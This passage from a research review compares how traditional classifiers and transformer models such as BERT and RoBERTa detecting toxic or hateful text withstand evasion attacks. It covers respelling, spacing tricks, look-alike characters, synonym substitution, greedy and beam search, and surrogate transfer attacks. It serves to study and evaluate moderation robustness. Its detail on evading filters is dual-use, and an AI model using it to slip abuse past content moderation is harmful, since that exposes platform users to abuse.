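Adding words barely changed the predictions of word-based logistic regression, although it should easily shift a weighted sum. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the model's three classes (hateful, offensive and neither). Most of the non-hateful training tweets were offensive, and ordinary English words are not evidence that a tweet is offensive, so adding them did not push hateful tweets into that class. A two-class version might have done much worse.

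Only the LSTM and the first CNN+GRU used the same data, and neither was more robust overall. The LSTM was more robust than the CNN+GRU to typos and digits but much less robust to added words. The paper says the CNN+GRU was more resilient to all the attacks, but this is inconsistent with its own figures.

In their final test, Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces and appended the word "love". The character-based logistic regression fell to 0.52, and all the word-based models fell to 0.01 or less. Removing the spaces alone had already brought the word-based models close to zero, and adding "love" lowered the character model's score by only another 0.02. The extra word therefore had little effect in these measurements, even though the attack is named after it. For four of the classifiers, the published table for this test lists different starting scores from those in the main experiment.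 Pajola (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, the thesis the paper is based on, gives the same final scores but starting scores that match the main experiment.

In a small experiment in the thesis, Pajola trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on the same data with trees of different depths. The models detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from the presence or absence of 10,000 common words. Deeper trees, which can combine more words in one decision, classified unaltered comments more accurately but lost more accuracy when common words were added. The shallowest trees lost no accuracy but were the least accurate on unaltered comments. So even within one traditional method, a setting that improves accuracy can reduce robustness.

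### The spacing attacks on a single dataset

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, repeated the spacing and "love" attacks with the same tweets for every classifier. They used the OLID test set and rebuilt three entries from the OffensEval contest: NULI and Vradivchev, the two top-ranked systems, which both use BERT, and MIDAS, the best system without BERT, in which one convolutional and two recurrent networks vote. They also tested a word list. The accuracy that they report is recall on the offensive tweets. Subtracting their reported drops from the starting values gives these figures, in percent:

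| System | Unaltered | Space after every character | Spaces removed | "Love" added | Spaces removed, "love" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61 | 67 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| Vradivchev (BERT) | 69 | 61 | 61 | 55 | 55 |
| MIDAS (CNN and recurrent) | 66 | 15 | 0 | 58 | 2 |
| Word list | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

MIDAS failed as the word-based networks had in 2018, but this time different data cannot be the reason, and the architecture may not be the main reason either. According to Rusert and colleagues, both BERT systems and the word list include a step that splits a string of letters back into likely words before classification, and MIDAS does not. The results support this explanation, since each of those three systems scores the same whether the tweet has too many spaces or none, as expected if the splitting step rebuilds the same text from both. When they added such a step to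 MIDAS, its recall after the combined attack rose from 2% to 33%, so the missing preprocessing accounted for roughly half of its loss.

The word list started with the lowest recall and lost none of it. After the combined attack, it found almost as many offensive tweets as Vradivchev and far more than MIDAS. Added words cannot affect a word list, and here the splitting step restored the word boundaries first. However, none of these attacks respells a word.

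The two BERT systems also responded differently from each other, even though they share an architecture. When the spacing changed, NULI's recall rose by 6 points, while Vradivchev's fell by 8. With 240 offensive tweets in the test set, these changes amount to about 14 and 19 tweets, so some of the difference may be chance. The systems also prepare their text differently. For example, Vradivchev removes very common words, and NULI turns emojis into English phrases.

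### Word counts, recurrent networks and BERT

Kurita and colleagues ran the best-known comparison that includes both a traditional model and a transformer. They compared logistic regression on words, two recurrent classifiers (one using fastText vectors, the other ELMo vectors), and a fine-tuned BERT. They trained all four on the same comments and tested them on the same altered comments.

In their fixed alteration, each word on the list of 50,000 toxic words receives one of three changes: its inner letters are out of order, some letters give way to look-alikes from other alphabets, or the most similarly spelled entry in a reference vocabulary takes its place, which produces common misspellings. The comment then ends with a repeated stretch of its own harmless text. Recall before and after, in percent, was as follows:

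| Classifier | Jigsaw 2018, before | After | Relative loss | OffensEval, before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2 | 34.4 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 60.4 |
| fastText | 90.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 35.0 | 44.7 |
| ELMo | 88.7 | 56.9 | 35.9 | 59.6 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 59.7 | 34.7 | 72.1 | 34.2 | 52.6 |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT kept the most recall and logistic regression kept the least. (Elsewhere the paper lists BERT's recall after the attack as 60.4%, a minor discrepancy.) On the OffensEval tweets, BERT lost a larger share of its recall than fastText or ELMo did, and its lead over them disappeared.

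In the second result, BERT flagged 173 of the 240 offensive tweets before the attack, fastText 152 and ELMo 143. Afterwards, BERT flagged 82 and the other two flagged 84 each, a difference far too small to rank them. BERT's large relative loss mostly reflects the extra tweets it caught before the attack and missed afterwards.

The tweets may have hurt BERT in particular because they are short, which leaves little context for reconstructing a damaged word, and because there were only 13,240 of them to train on, compared with about 159,000 Wikipedia comments. Kurita and colleagues did not test either explanation.

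The two parts of the attack were also tested separately on BERT. Repeated harmless text alone reduced its recall from 91.4% to 88.2% on Jigsaw and from 72.1% to 65.0% on OffensEval. Respelling alone reduced it to 60.8% on Jigsaw and 31.3% on OffensEval. Adding the harmless text to respelling made almost no further difference, so respelling accounts for nearly all the damage. On OffensEval, BERT flagged seven more tweets under the combined attack than under respelling alone.

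The word list is the main weakness of this comparison. It came from a logistic regression on word counts, the same kind of model as the traditional classifier in the test, so the attack damages the words such models rely on most. BERT may use phrases, or words to which a linear model gives little weight, and the attack leaves those intact. The list was drawn from a different collection of comments, Jigsaw 2019, which reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

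The size of this bias is unknown. The list is long enough to include mild words such as "silly" and "garbage", and a list based on BERT's behaviour would presumably share most of the obvious insults. But the original list missed some plainly abusive words, and Kurita and colleagues say this is why logistic regression kept as much recall as it did. A fairer test would be to build a second list from the words whose removal most lowers BERT's score, run both lists against both classifiers, and check whether the ranking changes.

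Different thresholds do not explain why some classifiers lost more recall than others. For each classifier, Kurita and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training data. The F1 and recall they report imply that, on the unaltered OffensEval tweets, BERT, fastText and ELMo each wrongly flagged about 61 of the 620 harmless tweets, so their thresholds were about equally lenient. Logistic regression wrongly flagged about 92, so its threshold was the most lenient of the four, yet it lost the most recall.

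### One added word

In *Towards Non-Toxic Landscapes*, D'Sa, Illina and Fohr (2019) varied only the pretrained vectors they fed into a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia comments. They compared word2vec and fastText, which always give a word the same vector, with BERT, whose vectors vary with the surrounding text. They then appended a swear word to every test comment, and in a separate run the word "love", and counted how many previously correct classifications became wrong.

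| Vectors | Harmless to toxic after a swear word | Toxic to harmless after "love" |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 88.0% | 6.5% |
| fastText | 78.1% | 4.8% |
| BERT | 37.5% | 4.1% |

Classifiers switched their label from harmless to toxic far more often than the reverse. With the two older kinds of vector, one added swear word was usually enough to get a harmless comment labelled toxic, whereas one friendly word rarely got an insult labelled harmless. Only the changes in the last column help someone evade a classifier, and those numbers are small. Gröndahl and colleagues reduced classifier performance much more by adding words, but they added at least ten.

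The classifier with BERT vectors was the most stable against both words, by a large margin for the swear word and a small one for "love", where all three classifiers did well. The training target mattered about as much as the choice of vectors. D'Sa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the average of the raters' judgements instead of a yes-or-no label, and flagged comments that scored above 0.6. The share of toxic comments that it labelled harmless because of "love" then rose from 4.1% to 7.6% with BERT vectors, and from 6.5% to 10.9% with word2vec.

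These results don't carry over directly to the usual BERT classifier, because D'Sa and colleagues used BERT only to produce vectors in this test. They also fine-tuned a complete BERT model, which had the best F1 on unaltered comments, but they did not attack it or a traditional model.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, compared Perspective API with HateSonar, an open-source program that uses logistic regression. They altered 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015 and measured the percentage of all tweets that moved out of the toxic category. Despite the study's date, its references end in 2019 and it describes Perspective as a convolutional network, so it covers an older generation of classifiers and includes no transformer.

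| Alteration | Perspective API | HateSonar |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the most toxic words | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Invisible characters in the most toxic word | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Look-alike letters | 57.2 | 47.7 |
| Underscores in place of spaces | 78.5 | 67.2 |
| Spaces removed | 79.8 | 48.3 |
| Underscores and look-alike letters | 79.8 | 68.2 |

HateSonar, a logistic regression model, was more robust than Perspective, a neural network, under every alteration. Kurita and colleagues found the opposite. But the test favoured HateSonar in at least two ways. Kahu and Ahuja found the most toxic words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far Perspective's score fell, then altered the same words for HateSonar. The attack was therefore partly adaptive against Perspective but only a transfer attack against HateSonar. They also counted a tweet as evading Perspective if its score was below 0.66,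 but as evading HateSonar only if HateSonar rated "neither" above both "hate speech" and "offensive language".

The second difference probably explains why removing the spaces seemed to harm HateSonar less than the word-based logistic regression in the 2018 study, although both learned from Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The logistic regression's F1 fell to 0.01, yet only 48.3% of the tweets escaped HateSonar. Over three quarters of the training tweets are offensive, so a model of this kind may well choose "offensive" when it recognises nothing in a comment. Gröndahl and colleagues were looking for hate speech and counted that answer as a miss, while Kahu and Ahuja counted it as a detection. If the models did default to "offensive", much of the gap between the two results comes from the scoring rule.

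The study's headline evasion rate of 86.8% against Perspective also needs careful interpretation, because it counts two different outcomes as evasion. When underscores and look-alike letters were combined, 79.8% of the tweets left the toxic category. For another 7% of the tweets, Perspective returned no score because it did not recognise the language. Whether those comments would appear depends on how the platform handles unscored text.

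Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, tested a current transformer, RoBERTa, but with random noise. They compared it with their own extension, RoBERTa-OTA, which adds a small graph of how categories of hate speech relate to one another. On 3,000 tweets, RoBERTa's accuracy was 97.5% without noise. It fell to 92.5%, 85.5% and 76.7% when they deleted 5%, 10% and 15% of the characters, but only to 94.2% when they deleted 10% of the words. RoBERTa-OTA's accuracy was 1 point higher on clean text and up to 4.2 points higher under noise.

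Random noise differs from evasion because it usually leaves the important word unchanged. If each character has a 5% chance of deletion, a particular five-letter insult survives intact about 77% of the time. Someone trying to get past a filter alters that word every time and can leave the rest of the comment readable. Results on random noise are therefore a reasonable guide to how well a classifier handles careless typing, but they tend to understate the effect of deliberate respelling at the same overall rate of change.

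The task makes the figures even less informative about evasion. All five categories in the test are types of hate speech (age, ethnicity, gender, religion and other). The classifier cannot label a tweet harmless, so an error means that it confused one type with another, such as hate based on gender with hate based on religion. A platform that removes all hate speech would still remove the tweet. The clean score may also be too high. The same RoBERTa model scored 95.0% in cross-validation, where no test tweet appears in the training data. Its higher score on the 3,000 tweets is hard to attribute to chance in a sample of that size, and one possible reason is that some of those tweets were in its training data.

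Abusaqer and Saquer did not test a traditional model on the noisy tweets. The comparison would have been useful because an earlier system that combined word counts with decision trees had scored 94.4% on clean text from the same dataset, within one percentage point of RoBERTa.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) applies the same alterations to classical and transformer-based detectors of phishing by text message. Decision-tree methods using weighted word counts failed almost completely when look-alike characters replaced letters, and changes to spacing did similar damage. A combined convolutional and recurrent network was less affected, but it also failed under heavy obfuscation. Accuracy on clean messages did not predict robustness. Phishing messages differ from insults because they have to retain a working link or a request, but word counts fail for the same reason in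 both cases.

### Rank order, remaining recall and relative loss

Whether transformers outperform other architectures depends partly on the measure. In the experiment by Kurita and colleagues, BERT had the highest recall on unaltered tweets. ELMo had the lowest, but it lost the smallest share of its recall when those tweets were altered. BERT, fastText and ELMo tied on recall after the attack. This last measure is the most useful of the three for a platform that expects evasion, provided that the false alarms are also comparable.

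Logistic regression on words had the lowest remaining recall in both datasets, but BERT's margin over it grew only on the Wikipedia comments, from 9 points to 25. On the tweets, the margin was 10 points both before and after the alterations. The evidence that BERT's advantage grows under attack therefore comes from only one dataset, and the test's word list may have put logistic regression at a disadvantage.

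The alterations also affected recall more than the choice of classifier did. On unaltered Wikipedia comments, logistic regression had a recall of 82% and BERT had 91%, but the attack reduced BERT's recall to 60%. On the tweets, too, BERT's recall under attack was lower than logistic regression's recall on unaltered text.

Some of the lost recall depends on the classification threshold. Kurita and colleagues altered the harmless comments in the test set as well as the toxic ones, and logistic regression then flagged fewer of both. On Jigsaw, its false alarms fell from about 70 to about 15 for every 100 toxic comments, while BERT's fell from about 75 to 42. Because logistic regression's false alarms fell so much further, a lower threshold would have recovered part of its recall. The gap after the attack is narrower in AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Logistic regression scored 0.877,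 BERT 0.901 and fastText 0.905. In practice, people have no reason to disguise harmless comments, so a platform that lowered its threshold to catch altered abuse would wrongly flag more ordinary comments.

None of these experiments compares the most robust traditional model with a transformer. Gröndahl and colleagues tested logistic regression on character n-grams before BERT existed, and Kurita and colleagues trained theirs on whole words. The large gap Kurita and colleagues found on Wikipedia comments is therefore between BERT and a word-counting model. It may be smaller, or reversed for some alterations, if the traditional model counts character n-grams.

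## Experiments in which the attack adapts to the classifier

A fixed alteration does not depend on the classifier under test, so many of its changes fall on words that hardly affect the score. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an attacker gains by using the classifier as a guide. Randomly modifying 10% of the words in each comment changed the answers of three toxicity classifiers for at most 1.4% of comments. When the attack used the classifier to choose the words and the modifications, the figure was between 82.5% and 94.8%, although it modified about the same share of words.

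### The four parts of an attack

An adaptive attack consists of a goal, a set of permitted changes, constraints and a search procedure. Bespalov and colleagues point out that many new attacks replace only one or two of these parts and take the rest from earlier work.

To evade a classifier with two labels, an attacker must change its output from toxic to harmless. Some classifiers can assign several labels at once, such as insult and threat, and ToxicTrap succeeds against these only if it removes every toxic label. Many general-purpose attacks count any wrong output as a success, including a harmless comment flagged as toxic, which does not help someone who wants abusive comments to stay online.

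The permitted changes are the misspellings, look-alike characters or near-synonyms that the attack may try. The constraints then reject versions that differ too much from the original, for example in meaning. Looser constraints make any classifier look weaker, so a success rate means little unless the constraints are reported with it.

The search decides which changes to try and in what order. Most attacks on toxicity classifiers use a greedy search, which ranks the words by importance and then works down the ranking. Take the comment "honestly you are such an idiot" and an invented classifier that scores it 0.91, with a threshold of 0.5. The attack may change two words. It first hides each word in turn behind a placeholder and measures how far the score falls:

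$$I(w_i)=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }w_i\text{ hidden})$$

| Hidden word | Score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| honestly | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| you | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| are | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| such | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| an | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| idiot | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The attack first tries to replace "idiot". One candidate is "genius", which occurs in similar sentences, but the constraint on meaning rules it out. "Fool" gives a score of 0.78, "simpleton" 0.62 and the typo "idoit" 0.55. None of these scores is low enough for the comment to pass, so the attack keeps the typo and also replaces "you" with "ya". The comment then passes with a score of 0.47.

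The attack submitted 11 versions: the original, six with one word hidden, three with a replacement for "idiot" and one with a replacement for "you". If each of the six words had four permitted replacements and any number of words could be changed, trying every combination would take $5^6$ = 15,625 submissions.

Greedy search saves effort by judging words one at a time, but this can make it overlook important words. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough to keep the score high, hiding one hardly changes the score, so both may rank low. Beam search reduces this problem by developing several partly altered versions in parallel, but it requires many more submissions to the classifier.

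### Five named attacks

The attacks that recur in this literature mostly share the greedy search but differ in what they replace a word with. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters, and according to Li and colleagues it chooses among these changes at random. Their own attack, TextBugger, also allows near-synonyms. It tries every option for a word and keeps the one that lowers the score most.

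PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. It ranks a word highly if it is important and has a replacement that lowers the score a lot. TextFooler looks for synonyms among a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart. It also checks the replacement's part of speech and how similar the new sentence is to the original. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) describes BERT-Attack as hiding the word and using BERT to fill the gap. The result usually reads naturally, but the new word may not be an insult.

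The choice of attack strongly affects measured robustness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with fastText, Facebook's text-classification software, and attacked it without using its internals. The DeepWordBug attack succeeded on 31.8% of comments and changed 10% of the words, while the TextBugger attack succeeded on 58.2% and changed 5.7%.

### Logistic regression and neural networks under TextBugger

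Li and colleagues also ran a white-box version of TextBugger against logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM. This version calculates each word's importance from the model's internals instead of by deleting words. They trained and tested all three classifiers on comments from the Jigsaw 2018 competition, half of them toxic and half harmless. All figures are percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the others if the attack targeted only comments that the classifier had labelled correctly.

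| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Attack success | Words changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.5 | 92.3 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Convolutional network | 93.5 | 82.5 | 10.8 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 90.7 | 94.8 | 9.5 | 4.7 |

On toxic comments, the LSTM was the easiest of the three models to fool, followed by logistic regression and then the other neural network. The same attack produced a different ranking on two datasets of film reviews, where the task was to tell praise from criticism. Logistic regression was the easiest to fool on both, and the LSTM was the hardest. Li and colleagues concluded from the review results that the linear model is more susceptible than the deep ones, but their toxic-comment results don't support that conclusion.

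### ToxicTrap against BERT and DistilBERT

Bespalov and colleagues carried out the most detailed adaptive tests of transformers on toxic comments. They ran ToxicTrap, with both character changes and near-synonyms, against three models. Two were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. One version labelled each comment toxic or harmless, and the other gave several labels. The third model was hateBERT, a BERT model with extra pretraining on abusive text, which sorted Davidson and colleagues' tweets into hateful, offensive and neither.

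| | DistilBERT, binary | DistilBERT, multilabel | BERT, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged before the attack (%) | 59.8 | 65.5 | 96.6 |
| Attack success (%) | 99.3 | 98.8 | 72.2 |
| Attack success, synonyms only (%) | 96.8 | 95.9 | 66.7 |
| Words changed (%) | 6.8 | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| Submissions per comment | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Toxic comments flagged after the attack (%) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 26.8 |

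The last row is the first row multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. After about 48 submissions per comment, each DistilBERT model still flagged fewer than one toxic comment in a hundred. A program with access to the scores can easily make that many submissions, though a person would find it tedious. Ranking words by gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, cut the number of submissions against the binary model to 27 but did not improve the success rate, which was 98.7%.

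Near-synonyms alone achieved 96.8% against the binary model, and adding misspellings raised this by only 2.5 percentage points. In one example, replacing "idiot" in "the village idiot" with a cruder insult lowered the toxicity score from 93% to less than 0.1%.

The number of synonyms the attack may consider affects its success rate much more on the tweets. The synonym-only attack succeeded on 33.7% of tweets when it could choose from the 5 nearest neighbours of each word, 66.7% with 20 neighbours and 70.0% with 50. More distant neighbours are more likely to be milder than the original word, so some of the additional tweets that evade the classifier may no longer be abusive.

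The robustness of BERT and DistilBERT cannot be compared directly because the two were never tested on the same data. BERT appears much more robust, but the tweets it was tested on make evasion harder for reasons unrelated to the model. About 82% of the test tweets are toxic, compared with about 5% of the Jigsaw comments. A model trained on these tweets may default to "offensive", as HateSonar does, in which case removing an insult is not enough to evade it.

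The greedy search also missed attacks that would have worked. Beam search succeeded on 90.1% of the tweets, using an average of 442 submissions, and cut the share of attacked tweets that BERT still flagged from 28% to 10%. Much of BERT's apparent robustness therefore came from the limits of the greedy search.

The paper limits changes to 10% of the words, yet the average for tweets is 19.4%. Short tweets may explain some of the excess, since changing one word in a five-word tweet changes 20% of it. The paper also describes its Jigsaw data as the 2018 Wikipedia comments, but the roughly 1.85 million comments and labels such as "sexual explicit" look more like the 2019 news-site comments. These problems don't cast much doubt on the 99% figure, but they make it harder to compare the results with other studies. Bespalov and colleagues didn't attack a traditional model, so their results show that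 transformers are vulnerable but not whether older classifiers are more so.

### Attacks built on one classifier and tried on another

An attacker who can't query a platform's classifier can practise on another one, called a surrogate. In the TextBugger experiments, comments that fooled one of the three models also fooled another between 21.5% and 35.6% of the time. That is far below the success rate against the first model, but the attacker doesn't need to query the second.

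Rusert and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the systems from their spacing experiments (the BERT systems NULI and Vradivchev, the network ensemble MIDAS, and the word list) and on Perspective API, which used a convolutional network at the time. Without querying the target, their attack finds the words that most affect the surrogate's output and replaces them with similar words until the surrogate no longer flags the tweet.

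The replacements come from word vectors that Rusert and colleagues tuned on 8.5 million deleted tweets. They expected some of these tweets to contain abuse that automatic filters had missed and people had reported. To build the collection, they removed every tweet that NULI, Vradivchev, MIDAS or the word list flagged, but they didn't apply Perspective because of its query limits. The tuned vectors therefore contain some information about four of the five targets, which a real attacker without access to those systems would lack.

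The table gives the percentage of offensive tweets that each system still flagged, calculated by subtracting the reported drops from the starting values. SOLID is a larger successor to OLID, and its test set has 3,002 offensive tweets.

| | NULI (BERT) | Vradivchev (BERT) | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, before the attack | 61 | 69 | 66 | 68 | 54 |
| Surrogate: NULI | – | 23 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
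| Surrogate: Vradivchev | 22 | – | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| Surrogate: MIDAS | 43 | 40 | – | 45 | 41 |
| Surrogate: Perspective | 39 | 32 | 38 | – | 41 |
| OLID, average after the attack | 35 | 32 | 37 | 41 | 38 |
| SOLID, before the attack | 96 | 93 | 99 | 97 | 82 |
| SOLID, average after the attack | 52 | 39 | 56 | 54 | 41 |

Among the four leading classifiers, the BERT system NULI had the smallest average drop on OLID, at 26 points, and the other BERT system, Vradivchev, had the largest, at 37. Because Vradivchev started 8 points higher, it finished only 3 points below NULI, a difference of about seven tweets. Both finished below the word list, which started lowest but lost only 16 points.

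These averages aren't quite comparable, because no system was tested against the attack built on itself. The attack built on NULI did the most damage, and only NULI wasn't tested against it. Against the two surrogates used on both BERT systems, MIDAS and Perspective, NULI lost an average of 20 points and Vradivchev lost 33, so NULI was more robust on these tweets even under the same attacks. Rusert and colleagues think the most likely cause is preprocessing, which leaves BERT with less context in Vradivchev than in NULI, but they didn't test this by swapping the two procedures.

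Both BERT systems did worst against attacks built on the other one. NULI kept 22% when the surrogate, the model the attack was built on, was Vradivchev, but 43% and 39% when the surrogate was a system without BERT. A classifier's result depends on how closely the surrogate resembles it, so a simple ranking by architecture is misleading. BERT is popular and freely available, so an attacker is quite likely to use it as the surrogate. A platform that uses a fine-tuned BERT should therefore expect a result closer to 22% than to 43%.

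The word list's good result on OLID is also fragile. When Rusert and colleagues used ordinary word vectors instead of the tuned ones, the list kept only 33% and NULI kept 39%, which reverses their order. On SOLID, the list was well behind every system except Vradivchev. Rusert and colleagues did not use the list as a surrogate, because it gives only a yes or no, so they never attacked it directly. Someone who knew or guessed its contents could replace every listed word. The other systems have the same problem in principle, since accuracy fell to nearly zero when the surrogate and the target were the same.

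MIDAS kept more than either BERT system on both datasets, though its lead over NULI on OLID was only 2 points. In a smaller test on Reddit comments that moderators had removed, versions of NULI and MIDAS each faced attacks built on the other. NULI fell 37 to 42 points from 92, and MIDAS fell 25 to 35 points from 99. This is weaker evidence about toxicity because moderators remove comments for many reasons besides offensive language. None of the three datasets shows that BERT systems as a group resist transferred word substitutions better than the older networks.

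Rusert and colleagues also used a separate network's attention weights to choose which words to replace. This generally did less damage. NULI, for example, lost an average of 17 points instead of 26.

### Comparisons from 2025

Gidatkar and colleagues report in their abstract an attack success rate of 93.75% against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5, an instruction-following model from Google. These figures aren't enough to rank toxicity classifiers, or even these three models.

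The tasks were film-review sentiment and question answering. TextFooler was tested on BERT with 100 short review texts. BERT classified 48 correctly before the attack, slightly worse than guessing between two answers, and the attack flipped 45 of those 48. BERT-Attack was tested on RoBERTa with 20 items. RoBERTa got 7 right, and the attack flipped none of them. Even if the attack's true success rate were 35%, all seven attempts would fail about one time in twenty ($0.65^7 \approx 0.05$). The paper doesn't report how many attempts the 0% for Flan-T5 is based on. It also gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another.

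With accuracy this low, the models may not have learned the tasks. A model that gives the same answer to every input has an attack success rate of zero, because no change to the text affects it. The paper does not rule this out for RoBERTa or Flan-T5. It also treats the roughly 240 queries per attempt against RoBERTa as computation that a good defence requires, but the attacker makes those queries, and makes more of them when the attack keeps failing.

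A larger study found that RoBERTa was vulnerable too. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, ran TextFooler against ten transformers fine-tuned to detect hate speech, using a balanced test set of 1,000 texts. The attack flipped 49.5% of RoBERTa-base's correct answers and 55.9% of BERT-base's. Across all ten models, the rate ranged from 42% for RoBERTa-large to 57% for BERT-large, so the larger BERT was no safer than the smaller one. These rates include harmless texts that the attack caused to be misclassified as hateful, so they don't measure evasion alone.

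Turbal and colleagues repeated the test with A2T, a white-box synonym attack. RoBERTa-large remained the most robust, but Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, moved from seventh place to second. Training the models to detect political or gender bias before training them to detect hate speech raised the average success of the two attacks for all ten models, by between 0.7 and 7.3 points. Accuracy on unaltered text barely changed for most of them, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

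Unlike the studies above, *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, by Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, attacks both traditional models and transformers. Some of the models count character n-grams. The researchers used one attack modelled on TextFooler and another that replaces letters with look-alikes, both guided by the classifier's scores. The table shows results for five of the classifiers on tweets. XGBoost is a traditional method that combines many decision trees, and CyberBERT is a BERT model fine-tuned to detect bullying.

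| Classifier | F1, unaltered | Success of word substitution (%) | Success of look-alike letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, words | 0.76 | 38 | 19 |
| XGBoost, characters | 0.73 | 61 | 35 |
| Support vector machine, words | 0.75 | 30 | 18 |
| GRU | 0.50 | 87 | 42 |
| CyberBERT | 0.75 | 15 | 10 |

CyberBERT and the two word-counting models have almost the same F1 on unaltered tweets, so they can be compared fairly. Both attacks succeeded about half as often against CyberBERT as against the other two. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a transformer resists adaptive attacks better than a traditional model.

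The character-based XGBoost did worse than the word-based version, even against look-alike letters. This is surprising because changing a letter leaves some of a word's character n-grams intact. One possible reason is that the models used only 1,000 features, which may have excluded most of the longer, more informative n-grams.

Two features of the study weaken the comparison. The attack could aim to get a harmless tweet flagged as well as to hide bullying, and 81% of the tweets are harmless, so most of the recorded successes could be false alarms. A classifier that rarely flags anything can also look robust. Word substitution succeeded only 11% of the time against XGBoost trained on word pairs, but that classifier had found just 16% of the bullying tweets before the attack.

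Missing results are also a problem. Juarez and colleagues give no figure for look-alike letters against the LSTM because every altered word fell outside its vocabulary, which they say makes the attack inapplicable. But in the 2018 experiments by Gröndahl and colleagues, hateful text got past such networks because it contained unknown words. The LSTM may therefore be one of the models most vulnerable to this attack.

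CyberBERT also processes only the first 30 tokens of a text. This matters little for tweets, which average 13 words, but the Instagram discussions in the same study average 590. CyberBERT therefore ignores most of each discussion, which makes its low success rates there hard to interpret.

### Why fixed and adaptive tests rank classifiers differently

When Rusert and colleagues removed all spaces from tweets and added "love", MIDAS did far worse than both BERT systems, but it did slightly better than both on average under the transferred word substitutions. The fixed and adaptive tests used the same tweets, so a difference in data can't explain the change in ranking. MIDAS lacks a word-splitting step, but this has no effect under the substitutions because they don't change the spaces.

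Tests also differ in how many chances they give the attacker. Let $a(x)$ be the version of comment $x$ that a fixed rule produces, and $A(x)$ the set of all versions that an adaptive attack may try. With a threshold $t$, the comment passes the fixed test if

$$f(a(x))\le t$$

and an unlimited adaptive attack succeeds if

$$\min_{x'\in A(x)} f(x')\le t$$

A fixed test measures how a classifier handles one version of each comment, while an adaptive test measures whether an attacker can find any version that it misses. Suppose that every toxic comment has 20 permitted versions. Classifier A misses each version with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Classifier B misses all 20 versions of 10% of comments and catches every version of the rest. If a fixed rule produces one version of each comment, 5% get past A and 10% get past B, so A looks better. If an attacker can try all 20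 versions, $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of comments get past A, while 10% still get past B.

Transformers may be more like classifier A. BERT still flagged about 60% of toxic Wikipedia comments under the fixed alterations of Kurita and colleagues, whereas DistilBERT flagged less than 1% under ToxicTrap. The models, data and permitted changes all differ, so the figures don't isolate the effect of ToxicTrap's search. But they are consistent with a classifier that flags most altered versions of a toxic comment and still, for nearly every comment, misses at least one version that an attack can find.

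However, adaptive attacks don't always reduce detection more than non-adaptive ones. Rusert and colleagues also tried VIPER, which replaces randomly chosen characters with look-alikes without using a classifier. When each character had a 40% chance of being replaced, the five systems flagged between 3% and 15% of the offensive tweets, fewer than after any of the transferred attacks with tuned vectors. But VIPER was allowed to alter far more of the text, which explains its stronger effect, and its changes are much easier to see.

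The search method can make some classifiers look more robust than they are. A greedy attack relies on small changes in the score to identify which words matter. If a classifier's score stays near 1 until several words have changed, the attack may fail even though a version that would pass exists. The jump from 72% to 90% when ToxicTrap switched to beam search shows how large this effect can be. An adaptive comparison is more informative if it applies the same permitted changes and constraints to every classifier, then increases the number of submissions until the success rates stop rising.

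## Human ratings of whether altered comments are still toxic

The success rates in the adaptive experiments count every altered comment that gets past the classifier, including any that are no longer abusive. Only human readers can identify those, so some researchers have asked people to rate altered comments.

### Why synonyms are riskier in toxic comments than in film reviews

Researchers often test word substitution on film reviews, where a close synonym rarely changes the correct label. A reviewer who calls a film "dreadful" instead of "awful" still dislikes it. But toxicity depends on a word's harshness as well as its meaning, and synonyms differ in harshness. Rusert and colleagues therefore expected that comments altered by ordinary synonym attacks would no longer be offensive, and built their own word vectors partly to avoid this.

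In one published ToxicTrap example, the writer of a tweet is glad that a band did not come back for another arena tour, and describes the tour with a vulgar adjective. ToxicTrap replaced the adjective with "lousy", and BERT then labelled the tweet harmless. The new word is also an adjective with nearly the same meaning, so the change met the attack's limits on meaning and part of speech. But the tweet is now an ordinary complaint, and BERT's new label is correct. When ToxicTrap used words that BERT predicted in place of the original, it changed an insult in one tweet to "child" and a slur in another to "wolf". Bespalov and colleagues acknowledge that this source of replacements did not always produce toxic phrases.

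Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its correct label. In their example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Toxicity classification is partly like this, because word choice alone can make a comment offensive. Misspellings mostly avoid the problem because the word stays the same.

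### Ratings of respelled comments

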